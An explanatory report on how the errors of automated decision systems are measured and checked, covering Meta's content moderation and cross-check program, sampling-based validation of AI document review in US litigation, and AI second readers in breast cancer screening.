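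Facebook's moderators once spent most of their time on posts that users had reported. According to Meta, they spent too much of it on posts that were minor violations or clearly within the rules, and too little on the most harmful ones. Many of their decisions were also of little use for training the company's software. By 2020 Meta had stopped reviewing reports in order of arrival. King and Gotimer, two directors at Meta, explained in *How We Review Content* that software now ranked all suspicious posts, including those no user had reported.

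The ranking depends on how much harm a post could cause, how quickly people are sharing it and how likely it is to break the rules. Meta doesn't say how it combines these factors, but a simple version would multiply them:

expected harm = chance of a violation × future views × harm per view

Suppose one post has a 30% chance of being a real threat of violence and will get another 20,000 views. Another post is an insult that is 95% certain to break the rules but will get only 500 more views. If each view of a threat does five times as much harm as a view of an insult, the possible threat scores 30,000 and the insult 475. Moderators would see the possible threat first, even though it probably breaks no rule. Views are used here in much the same way as dollar amounts in a financial audit, except that Meta has to predict them.

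A post can do serious harm even if few people see it. A cruel post about a schoolchild might have only 30 viewers, all of them classmates. King and Gotimer named bullying as something people need to judge, because it depends heavily on context. But they also expected moderators to see fewer reports of less severe posts with small audiences, so whether a moderator reviews a case like this depends largely on the software's rating of its severity.

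When the software rates a post as almost certain to break the rules, it may remove the post without human review. If the removal is a mistake, a moderator may find out only if the user appeals or the post is included in a sample. The software is also trained on moderators' decisions, so the feedback problem that affects tax audits can arise too.

### A million mistakes a day

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review some of its most difficult decisions. In its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* (2022), the Board reported that Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules, for example by removing a post or covering it with a warning. If 99% of those decisions were right, about a million a day would still be wrong.

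About 0.01% of the posts that Meta had identified for enforcement, or roughly 10,000 a day, reached staff who could apply all of its rules and exceptions. Even if Meta had been wrong about all 10,000, these staff could have corrected only 1% of the million mistakes.

### Extra review for prominent accounts

Those 10,000 posts came through cross-check, a system that Meta started in 2013 to prevent the wrongful removals it considered most damaging. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal, using documents from the former employee Frances Haugen, reported that cross-check exempted influential users from normal moderation. Meta then asked the Board to review it.

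One part of cross-check guarantees extra human review to accounts on Meta's lists. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, the lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities in October 2021. These included politicians, publishers, human rights defenders and valuable advertisers. The other part, which Meta introduced in 2021, can select a post from any account. Software ranks posts by the sensitivity of the topic, the severity of the penalty, the chance that the first decision was wrong, the likely audience and the identity of the account.

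When Meta's software or a moderator flags a post from a listed account, a regional team reviews it. If that team finds a violation, a more specialised team reviews the post again and can refer difficult cases as far up as the company's senior leaders. A post can go through up to five reviews in total. If reviewers find no violation at any stage, the process ends and the post stays up.

This prevents wrongful removals but leaves more harmful posts online. Suppose each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent. After two extra reviews, an innocent post has only a 1% chance of removal (0.1²), while a post that breaks the rules has a 19% chance of staying up (1 − 0.9²). Without cross-check, both would have been removed after the first decision. Meta told the Board that it preferred to err on the side of leaving these posts up, because of the "perception of censorship".

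Posts also stay visible during the reviews. Decisions on listed accounts took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for posts from the United States. One took 222 days. Meta acknowledged that posts get most of their views soon after they go up, so removing one after five days may prevent little of the harm. The Board cites press reports about a Brazilian football star who posted intimate images of another person without consent. The video had 56 million views before Meta removed it, and the company blamed the delay on a backlog.

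### The Board's objection and Meta's defence

The Board objected that choosing posts by the importance of the speaker protects some users more than others. Before Meta could remove a listed user's post, the post had to reach staff who could make exceptions, such as the one for newsworthy posts. Very few other posts reached these staff. One criterion for listing a user was how senior the executives dealing with a mistake would have to be. Business partners and government leaders had a clearer way onto the lists than journalists and civil society groups did.

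The lists also took moderators' time away from other people's posts. Regional teams had to deal with listed accounts first. If they didn't reach a software-selected post within two to four days, Meta carried out its original decision. Yet when reviewers checked such posts in early 2022, they found that 70% to 80% broke no rule. The unchecked posts had lower priority, so the share of mistakes among them may have been smaller. Meta could have measured that share by reviewing a random sample of them.

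For listed accounts, reviewers reversed between 30% and 90% of the original decisions, depending on the period. Meta used this rate as evidence that cross-check worked, but reviewers might have reversed many decisions because the originals were poor or because the reviewers were lenient with important people. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check was more accurate than ordinary moderation.

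Meta defends cross-check by arguing that some mistakes have worse consequences than others. It can protect a journalist reporting from a war zone, or a dissident whose opponents organise false reports. Wrongly removing a popular page also affects everyone who follows it. Meta adds that reviewers apply the same rules to all users. The argument about consequences is reasonable, but a large audience also increases the harm from a post that does break the rules, so it is a reason to review the post quickly rather than leave it up for days.

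Meta had changed some of this before the Board published its opinion. Until September 2020 most employees could add an account to the lists, but now only a designated group can. Most entries expire after a year, although those for government accounts have no default expiry date. The Board made 32 recommendations, including that Meta create a separate queue for users whose posts matter for human rights and immediately remove or hide posts that appear to be serious violations. In response, Meta promised time limits for decisions and more reviewers who know the local language and region. It said only that it was exploring whether to let civil society groups nominate accounts.

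### Language models as moderators

In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would give much of its moderators' work to more advanced AI systems and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company had started testing tools built on large language models. People will still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

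Later press reports suggested that the change was already well under way. The Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review, and that the share would reach about 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* both rely on the Financial Times. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) attributes the 50% figure to Meta, via the news site Axios. Its headline refers to staff, but the 90% figure in the Financial Times is for review tasks involving certain types of content.

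According to The Decoder, Meta says its language models have made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations in tests since March. Meta's March announcement gave results for particular problems rather than an overall comparison. For sexual solicitation, for example, the new systems caught twice as many violations as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

The 13% is a relative figure, so the models would be wrong in 8.7% of cases if people were wrong in 10%, and in about 1.7% if people were wrong in 2%. An average can also hide worse results for some users. Suppose people make errors at the same rate in every language. If the models made 20% fewer errors than people in languages with 90% of the posts and 50% more in the rest, total errors would still fall by 13% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87).

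The result also depends on who decides what counts as an error. Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using the model, according to the company's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the models learn from reviewers' past decisions. As with the British model for benefit advances, comparing the models with reviewers can't reveal mistakes that both make, such as treating a certain kind of satire as hate speech.

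One insider told the Financial Times that the models still remove harmless posts or quietly limit who sees them, and that oversight is too weak for such a fast rollout. Other sources said the rollout's main purpose was to save billions of dollars to help pay for Meta's investments in AI, which the company denies.

In Aswad, Carozza and colleagues' *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs responded to the March announcement. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better coverage of neglected languages and less exposure of moderators to disturbing material. But they warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm and coded language, and asked Meta to regularly audit the models' actual performance and publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

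### Measuring mistakes with samples

Sampling can show how the whole system performs after testing ends. Meta's *Precision* describes how the company estimates the share of its removals and other actions that were correct. Staff label samples of the affected posts. Two people may label the same post, and a third decides if they disagree.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first results, with precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026. Both figures are well below the 99% in the Board's example. At 91%, 100 million removals would include nine million mistakes. Meta also points out that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post, a much smaller figure because most posts are never considered for removal.

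Precision doesn't count harmful posts that stay up. Meta uses other samples to estimate how common those are, and credits language models with reducing nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. However, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had announced that AI would also start helping with this measurement, so part of the fall could reflect the change in measurement. If similar models moderate posts and label the samples, the estimate will leave out harmful posts that both the moderating and labeling models miss.

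### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to publish regular reports on their moderation. Under Article 15, platforms that use automated tools must include indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The reports must also include how many complaints the platforms received and how many decisions they reversed. Under Article 42, the largest platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, must report every six months and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language.

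The Act doesn't define the error rate, which can vary enormously depending on how it is calculated. Suppose software removes a million posts, 90,000 of them wrongly. People appeal 10% of the wrongful removals (9,000) and 2% of the others (18,200). Reviewers restore 80% of the wrongly removed posts they see (7,200) and reject all the other appeals.

| Method | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
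| Random sample of removals, on average | 90,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 9% |
| Successful appeals as a share of removals | 7,200 ÷ 1,000,000 | 0.7% |
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 7,200 ÷ 27,200 | 26% |

The 0.7% is the true error rate (9%) multiplied by the share of wronged users who appeal (10%) and the share of those appeals that succeed (80%). If the platform made its appeal form harder to find and half as many people used it, this figure would fall to 0.36% without any improvement in the software. The 26% is too high because people are more likely to appeal when they have good grounds. The platform can't correct either figure without knowing who doesn't appeal. A random sample avoids the problem because it includes those people's posts.

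Appeals do let people get their own posts back, which a random sample rarely does. Under Article 20, platforms can't decide complaints by automated means alone. A sudden rise in successful appeals could also reveal a fault quickly, such as the bug that briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals in late 2025.

### What outsiders can't check

Nobody outside Meta can recalculate its 91% figure without the sampled posts, their labels and the method of selection. It is also a worldwide average that combines decisions by software and people, so it can't show whether language models make fewer errors than human moderators, or how the models perform in a particular country during a war.

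Even the Oversight Board has had trouble getting information. When it asked Meta 74 questions about cross-check, Meta answered 58 fully, 11 partly and five not at all. The Board has since had early access to the language-model system and is using what it learned in new guidance for the industry, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). Because that access is confidential, readers may not be able to verify all the evidence behind the guidance.

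The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and to give approved researchers access to some data. If the data included removed posts, researchers could draw a random sample and judge the removals for themselves.

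## Searching documents for lawsuits: sampling what the system discarded

Outsiders can't easily check Meta's error rates because the company holds the posts. In a lawsuit, a court can make a company hand over documents, but the company still does the searching. Under the US procedure called discovery, each side requests relevant documents, and the other side must make a reasonable search for them. The searching side may withhold privileged documents, such as confidential legal advice. The search must be proportionate to the case but doesn't have to be perfect.

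A large company may have millions of emails and files, far more than its lawyers can read, so lawyers have traditionally narrowed the collection with keywords. In 1985 Blair and Maron tested this method with lawyers and paralegals, who searched for documents about a train accident until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, point out that 79% of the documents retrieved were relevant, and that people often mistake such a high share for a sign that little is missing.

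### Technology-assisted review

In technology-assisted review, a model learns from people's decisions which documents are likely to be relevant. The version that Grossman and Cormack recommend, and whose name they have trademarked, is continuous active learning:

1. Lawyers give the model one or more examples of relevant documents.
2. The model learns which words and phrases distinguish relevant documents and scores the rest of the collection.
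3. People read some of the highest-scoring documents and label each one relevant or not.
4. The model learns from the new labels and scores the unread documents again.
5. People repeat steps 3 and 4 until very few of the top documents are relevant, and those few are neither new nor important. They discard the remaining documents unread.

In an older version, the model stops learning after a training phase. People test it on a separate set of documents, then review the documents it ranks above a cut-off. With generative AI, a lawyer writes instructions describing which documents are relevant, tests them on a sample and revises them. The language model then labels every document.

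Continuous active learning is a form of targeted review, so it has the same feedback problem as tax audits. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, therefore advises lawyers to sample some low-ranked documents during the review.

### The elusion test

Lawyers often check the search with an elusion test. They draw a random sample of the documents the system discarded and count how many are relevant. The share of the sample that is relevant is called the elusion rate, and a low rate can seem reassuring.

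Suppose the pile contains 1,000,000 documents and 1% of them are relevant. The review has missed 10,000. If it found 10,000, its recall is

recall = found / (found + missed) = 10,000 / 20,000 = 50%

If it had found 90,000, recall would be 90% with the same elusion rate. Grossman and Cormack note that if 1% of the documents in a collection are relevant, a review that found nothing would also have an elusion rate of 1%.

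Lawyers can avoid this mistake by calculating recall, but the test has another weakness. It covers only documents that nobody read, so it can't detect relevant ones that reviewers read and rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by a consultant who advises plaintiffs, illustrates this with an invented review of five million documents:

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
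|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers labelled relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers labelled not relevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Discarded unread | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |
| Total | 5,000,000 | 3,000 | 690 | 605,000 |

Sampling only the unread documents would mean assuming that the reviewers had made no mistakes, which gives an estimated recall of 76% (250,000 / 330,000). The full sample gives an estimate of 37% (225,000 / 605,000).

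Reviewers who wrongly reject 40% of what they discard would be unusually bad, but large gaps between the two methods' estimates also occur in practice. A 2024 study that Grossman co-wrote compared the methods on a real collection of 169,000 documents. In five of its comparisons, the elusion method overestimated recall by between 16 and 36 percentage points. In one of those, it estimated recall at 91%, while the fuller sample gave 55%.

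### Blind samples from every pile

Grossman and Cormack propose sampling 400 documents that the review labelled relevant, 400 that reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the model discarded. If lawyers first used keywords to shrink the collection, they should sample another 1,600 from the documents the keywords removed. Each stage loses some relevant documents, and the losses compound. If the keywords, the model and the reviewers each keep 70% of the relevant documents that reach them, the whole process finds only 34% (0.7³).

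A lawyer who knows the case then judges all the sampled documents in shuffled order, without seeing which pile each came from, its earlier label or its score. This guards against confirmation bias. Britain's benefits department mixes control cases with flagged ones for the same reason.

The lawyer's judgement isn't a perfect standard either. When two competent teams label the same collection, each team marks as relevant no more than about 70% of the documents that the other does. For this reason, Grossman and Cormack regard a measured recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review. They don't treat it as proof, because recall counts a trivial email and a crucial one equally. They also advise lawyers to read the missed documents in the sample and to search the discarded documents for important kinds they can anticipate. This targeted search supplements the random sample, which could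 easily contain no documents from a small but important group.

### Why rare documents need large samples

A common rule in the field is that a sample of about 2,400 documents gives an estimate within two percentage points. That is true for the share of the collection that is relevant, but a two-point margin isn't much help when the share is about 2%. The rule also doesn't apply to recall. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, estimating recall to within five points requires about 385 *relevant* documents in the sample. To contain that many, a simple random sample needs about 770 documents if half the collection is relevant and about 19,250 if 2% is.

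In one example, a collection has 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are relevant. Lawyers sample 1,500 of the 491,500 documents that the review rejected and find ten relevant ones. This implies that the review missed about 3,300 relevant documents and that its recall, the share of relevant documents it found, was 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 83%. Even that range is too narrow, because it ignores the uncertainty in the 10,000 figure, which was estimated from an earlier sample.

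A discarded pile can still hold many relevant documents even if a sample of it contains none. For a sample of 1,600 with no relevant documents, Grossman and Cormack put the upper limit on the share of relevant documents in the pile at 0.23%. In a pile of a million, that could be 2,300 documents. A review that had found 10,000 relevant documents would then have a recall of at least 81%, but for one that had found 1,000, recall could be as low as 30%.

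### Generative AI against a team of reviewers

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of generative AI with a conventional review. Both processed the same 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. The test of relevance required legal judgement: a document had to show compliance with US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, or violation or reckless disregard of them. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, gives the main results:

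| | Generative AI | Reviewers with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| People | 1 lawyer | 24 reviewers |
| Hours of work | 18 | 1,123 |

The AI was less precise, meaning that a larger share of the documents it labelled relevant were irrelevant. Both tools came from Relativity, which now uses the study to advertise a 98% reduction in review hours (Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test*).

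The conventional review's elusion test found no relevant documents in a sample of the discarded pile, so the software reported a recall of 100%. Reviewers had read the missing documents and wrongly rejected them, and the model was then trained on these mistakes. Redgrave's researchers attribute the 64% to the combined work of the reviewers, the quality checks and the set-up, so a better team might have come closer to the AI's result.

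The recall figures depend on one expert, who judged a random sample of 1,000 documents blind and called 73 relevant. Of those, the AI found about 64 and the reviewers about 47. The 95% ranges are roughly 78% to 93% for the AI and 53% to 74% for the reviewers, so chance is unlikely to explain the AI's lead.

The researchers then showed the expert the AI's reasoning on 151 documents that he had called not relevant. He changed his mind about ten and moved another six to "borderline". If he was right to change the ten, his first attempt had found 73 of 83 relevant documents, or 88%, the same as the AI's score against his original answers.

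Cameron objects that the AI's reasoning may have persuaded the expert to change answers that were right. No second expert checked the new answers, and the researchers didn't show him the AI's reasoning on documents that he had called relevant. The AI had rejected about nine of those, and he might have deferred to it on some of them too, as some participants did in the heart-sound experiment.

The ten changes make the 88% figure less exact, but they don't affect which method did better. If all ten documents were relevant, recall would be between 77% and 89% for the AI and between 57% and 69% for the reviewers, depending on how many of the ten each had found.

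Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, recommend a similar second look in ordinary cases. After judging the sample blind, the validators would see the original labels, reconsider the documents on which they disagreed and log every change. This can correct mistakes. But when people reconsider only their disagreements with a system, every change brings them closer to it, so measured recall can rise but never fall. Lawyers can use the log to report the figures from before and after the changes.

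### The LinkedIn ruling

A few weeks after the Redgrave study, a federal court in California ruled on LinkedIn's use of the same generative AI tool, aiR. LinkedIn Premium subscribers are suing the company, alleging that it monopolised professional social networking. LinkedIn planned to narrow its files with 25 keyword searches and have aiR review the remaining 204,444 documents for relevance. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, LinkedIn told the plaintiffs that it had used no training documents, that the AI would make the final decisions and that people would check samples from each category.

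Judge Laurel Beeler rejected the plaintiffs' three requests about the tool:

| Request | Reason for refusal |
|---|---|
| Stop LinkedIn using keywords before the AI | The plaintiffs hadn't shown that the searches were inadequate |
| Run the AI on all the files of 19 employees | This would mean processing several terabytes, at disproportionate cost |
| Disclose elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking the AI | LinkedIn had already disclosed what the order on electronic documents required, and the plaintiffs had identified no specific fault |

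The order on electronic documents had required each side to say whether it would use technology-assisted review. Beeler held that aiR was a form of it, so telling the plaintiffs about the tool was enough. But she ordered the two sides to discuss the keywords, and the plaintiffs could return to court if they couldn't agree.

Peck, who as a judge wrote the first opinion approving technology-assisted review in 2012, describes Beeler's ruling as the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance (*Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, 2026). But the plaintiffs never challenged LinkedIn's plan to let the AI make those decisions, so Beeler didn't have to weigh arguments against it. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it contains no finding about the tool's accuracy.

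### Should companies have to disclose the figures?

Beeler treated the third request as "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how a company searched its files rather than the facts of the case. Courts dislike these inquiries because they rarely help to decide the claims and can cost more than they are worth. Courts also generally assume that a company knows best how to search its own files. The company's lawyers must certify that their response follows a reasonable inquiry. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) argues that generative AI simply replaces one predictive model with another and needs no new rules. Singling it out could also encourage companies to return to manual review, whose errors they rarely measure.

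The argument for disclosure is that only the company can sample the documents it discarded. Under Beeler's ruling, the plaintiffs have to identify a specific fault before they can see the figures that might reveal one. They can look for indirect signs, such as an email that mentions an attachment they never received, but a document that nothing else mentions leaves no such sign. Trusting the company's lawyers does not fully solve this, even if they are honest, because the lawyers in a review like Redgrave's could have certified it in good faith after an elusion test that reported 100% recall.

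Cost is a weak objection in LinkedIn's case, because people were already checking samples. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* says the plaintiffs were in effect asking for the results of that check. Even a new sample of 2,400 documents would be only about 1% of the 204,444. Arguments between the two sides' experts about what the figures meant would probably cost more.

An elusion rate would have been more informative here than in the Redgrave study. The AI made all the relevance decisions, so no human reviewers could have rejected relevant documents outside the discarded pile. The plaintiffs would still have needed to know how many documents the AI accepted and how many of those were relevant. None of these figures would have covered documents that the 25 keyword searches had already removed.

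Courts have been more demanding when the two sides were still disputing how to check a review. ACEDS reports that in lawsuits over insulin prices and over sexual assaults by Uber drivers, judges rejected plans to use only an elusion test and required samples from all three piles. In another California case, James v. Cerebras, both sides agreed in advance to share their AI instructions, elusion rates and other validation figures (ACEDS, *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate*, 2026). *Old Rules, New Tools* (Davies, Wenzel and Guruli, 2026) advises parties who want such figures to put detailed disclosure terms in their agreement before discovery begins.

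Under Grossman and Cormack's model agreement, the company would give the other side its recall estimate and a table showing which pile each sampled document came from and how the blind reviewer labelled it. It would also hand over the relevant documents the sample uncovered, except privileged ones. The two sides could then discuss whether the missed documents were important enough to justify more searching and, if they disagreed, ask the court to decide.

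## Breast screening: a second opinion when readers disagree

Many European breast screening programmes have two people judge every case and ask for a further opinion when they disagree, whereas lawyers who check a document search usually recheck only a sample of what the reviewers rejected. The screening programmes also learn, sometimes years later, which women had cancer, so researchers can check how often the further opinion was wrong.

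### Double reading and arbitration

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. Two readers, usually radiologists or specially trained radiographers, each decide whether the woman should come back for more tests. *Breast screening*, the programme's guidance on reading images, requires this double reading. Screening staff call the decision to bring a woman back a "recall". They use "sensitivity" for what lawyers searching documents call recall.

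If only one reader wants to call the woman back, the case goes to arbitration. *Arbitration guidance*, an older NHS document, describes some services where a third reader decides alone and others where a small panel does. Some centres arbitrate only disagreements, so a woman whom both readers flag goes straight to a clinic for tests. Others also arbitrate the cases that both readers flag. Under both rules, nobody reviews a case that both readers clear, so if both miss a cancer, the error is discovered only when the cancer is found some other way.

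The two opinions aren't always independent. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied five NHS services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, and in four of them the second reader could see the first reader's decision. A second reader who defers to the first will disagree less often, which leaves fewer chances to correct a mistake.

Most disagreements don't involve cancer. In *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, Robinson and Johnston (2024) reviewed 815 disagreements over two years at a unit in Northern Ireland. Staff called back 312 women and found 40 cancers, about one for every 20 disagreements.

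Arbitrators can also dismiss a correct warning. In Norway, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus meeting discusses every case that either flags. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* followed 487,118 Norwegian women. Only one radiologist had flagged 23% of the 3,024 cancers found by screening, which shows the value of a second reader. Another 911 cancers were interval cancers, which appear after a clear result and before the next screening. In 117 of these cases (12.8%), at least one radiologist had flagged the mammogram and the meeting had decided not to call the woman back.

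### Replacing the second reader with AI

The UK has about 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and AI could do half of the initial reading. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested how this would affect arbitration. The AI system and some of the researchers came from Google.

The researchers took past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres, mostly from 2016, and used medical records to find out who had cancer within 39 months. The AI couldn't handle 8.7% of the cases, such as women with implants, and a few others had poor records, which left 45,602 women. The researchers kept both original readers' decisions in the "human arm" of the study and replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's in the "AI arm". Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases in both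 arms under each centre's own rule. They could see any earlier mammograms, the first reader's notes and the areas the AI had marked. Their decisions had no effect on anyone's care.

| | Centre 1 (arbitrates disagreements) | Centre 2 (arbitrates everything flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Screen reads, human arm | 46,038 | 45,166 |
| Screen reads, AI arm | 23,019 | 22,583 |
| Arbitrations, human arm | 891 | 2,558 |
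| Arbitrations, AI arm | 2,158 (+142%) | 3,125 (+22%) |

The percentages differ so much partly because centre 2 already arbitrated 11.3% of its cases, compared with 3.9% at centre 1. Readers at centre 2 flagged women more freely before arbitration, perhaps because they knew colleagues would look at every flag.

Arbitration takes longer than an ordinary reading. Assuming it takes five times as long, Warren and colleagues estimate that AI would cut total reading time by 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2. The same assumption applied to the numbers in the table gives a smaller reduction, about a third at each centre. Cases the AI can't read would make it slightly smaller still, because they still need two people.

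Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. The table shows the share of cancers that at least one reader, human or AI, flagged before arbitration, and the share for which the woman would have been called back after arbitration.

| Cancers | Number | Human arm: before | Human arm: after | AI arm: before | AI arm: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
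| Interval cancers | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Found at the next screening | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All | 723 | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

The AI arm did at least as well as the human arm overall, within the five-point margin that the researchers had set in advance. It also called back slightly fewer women without cancer, 3.2% compared with 3.5%. But the main hope for the AI was that it would catch cancers that two people had missed. There were 371 of these, counting interval cancers and those found at the next screening. The number that arbitration lets through is the number flagged multiplied by the share that survive:

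human arm: 51 flagged × 41% = 21

AI arm: 124 flagged × 25% = 31

The AI arm had more than twice as many correct warnings as the other arm, but it called back only ten more women. If 41% of its correct warnings had led to a recall, as in the other arm, it would have called back about 51 women instead of 31.

The first row of the table shows that arbitration is also inconsistent. The original screening had found all 352 of those cancers, but the new arbitrators in the human arm, where no AI was involved, dismissed 26 of them. They may have been less careful because no patient depended on their decisions, but two competent pairs can also disagree about a difficult image.

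### Why arbitrators rejected correct warnings

In 93 cases, the arbitrators overruled the AI after it flagged a woman who had cancer or developed it within the 39 months. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers. Another 28 were interval cancers, and the next screening found the other 52.

The AI sometimes flagged the right woman but marked the wrong area. Experts had recorded where the cancer was, or where it later appeared, for 84 of the 93 women. The AI had marked only the correct area in 24 cases and the correct area plus others in 20. In four women with more than one cancer, it had found one and missed another. In the remaining 36, it hadn't located the cancer at all. An arbitrator who rejected a mark on a harmless area judged that area correctly, even though the woman had cancer or would develop it. More tests might still have found the cancer, but the arbitrators had no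 good reason to order them.

Arbitrators may have had several reasons for overruling the AI when it had marked the right area. About 75% of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all the cases arbitrated in the AI arm. The AI doesn't use earlier images, so arbitrators may have concluded that a suspicious area was harmless because it had looked the same three years earlier. Extra marks in the wrong places may also have made the AI seem unreliable. The overruled group averaged 1.27 false marks per woman, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. The system didn't show a confidence level or the reasons for its marks, so arbitrators couldn't easily tell a strong warning from a weak one.

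The arbitrators also had good reason to expect false alarms. Of the 8,732 arbitrations, 8,148 involved women without cancer, so a pair that dismissed every case would have been right 93% of the time. The rarity of cancer may have made arbitrators more likely to miss it, though the researchers didn't test this. By the end, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they only "somewhat trusted" the AI, and 12 said it raised too many alarms about calcium deposits.

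Simply trusting the AI more would have led to many unnecessary call-backs. The arbitrators wrongly overruled it for 93 women with cancer but correctly overruled it for 2,307 women without cancer. Calling back everyone in both groups would have meant about 25 unnecessary call-backs for each woman with cancer, compared with about four in the AI arm after arbitration. The arbitrators' habit of dismissing these flags was reasonable on average, but they couldn't pick out the few that deserved more attention.

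Warren and colleagues suggest that the AI should have access to earlier mammograms, make fewer false marks and show how confident it is in each mark. They also suggest telling readers which of the AI's warnings turned out to be right. In ordinary practice, an arbitrator may not learn about a wrongly dismissed cancer for years.

A programme could also keep a record of the flags that arbitrators dismiss. In the Norwegian study, women whose cases the consensus meetings had dismissed had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer compared with women whom both radiologists had cleared. The programme could use these disagreements to offer some of the women an earlier mammogram or a different kind of scan. Most of them still have a low risk, however. Williams, Deane and colleagues (2021), in *Does arbitration work?*, checked 829 women whom arbitrators at Shrewsbury and Telford hospitals had returned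 to routine screening. The next round found a cancer on the same side in 11.

### How readers treat an opinion from AI

Warren and colleagues couldn't hide which cases involved AI, so their study can't show whether arbitrators would have treated the same marks differently if a colleague had made them. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in France. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each case, the researchers chose at random whether the first reading came from an AI system or one of five other radiologists, and whether to tell the second reader which it was. The first reader's marks always appeared as the same kind of box.

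When second readers knew that the first reading came from AI, they corrected a mistake in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when they didn't know. Their odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from AI, after adjusting for whether that reading was right. They mostly corrected the AI's false alarms. In the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, some participants gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's. The French radiologists may have been more sceptical because they had received a summary of their system's performance and common mistakes.

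The extra scrutiny didn't make up for the AI's errors. The AI flagged more healthy breasts than the radiologists did, and final decisions were right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first, compared with 85.0% when a radiologist read first.

The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, and in all 13 cases the first reader was the AI. They knew the marks were the AI's in seven cases and didn't know in six, so distrust of AI can hardly be the main reason. The radiologists may have found the AI's boxes less convincing because of their size or position, or because false marks appeared on the same images. The study was small, and nearly 40% of the women had cancer, which probably made readers more alert than they would be in ordinary screening. The readers also had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

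A larger Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD suggests that groups of radiologists may need more convincing by AI than by a colleague. An AI system read mammograms alongside two radiologists, and a consensus discussion dealt with every case that any of the three had flagged. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the discussions led to these results:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share of women called back | Share of those called back who had cancer |
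|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |

The groups called back women flagged only by a radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by AI, but were much less likely to find cancer in them. This suggests that a suspicious area had to look worse before the groups would act on the AI's flag alone. Alternatively, the AI's flags may have been easier to sort into cancers and false alarms. Following up the women who weren't called back should help settle this by showing whether the groups dismissed more cancers when only the AI had raised the flag.

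### AI as an extra reader

AI can also check the work of two human readers without replacing either. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the GEMINI study, which did this for 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area in 2023. Two people read each mammogram as usual, with arbitration if necessary, without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to call the woman back but the AI had flagged her for recall, readers looked at the case again with the AI's marks.

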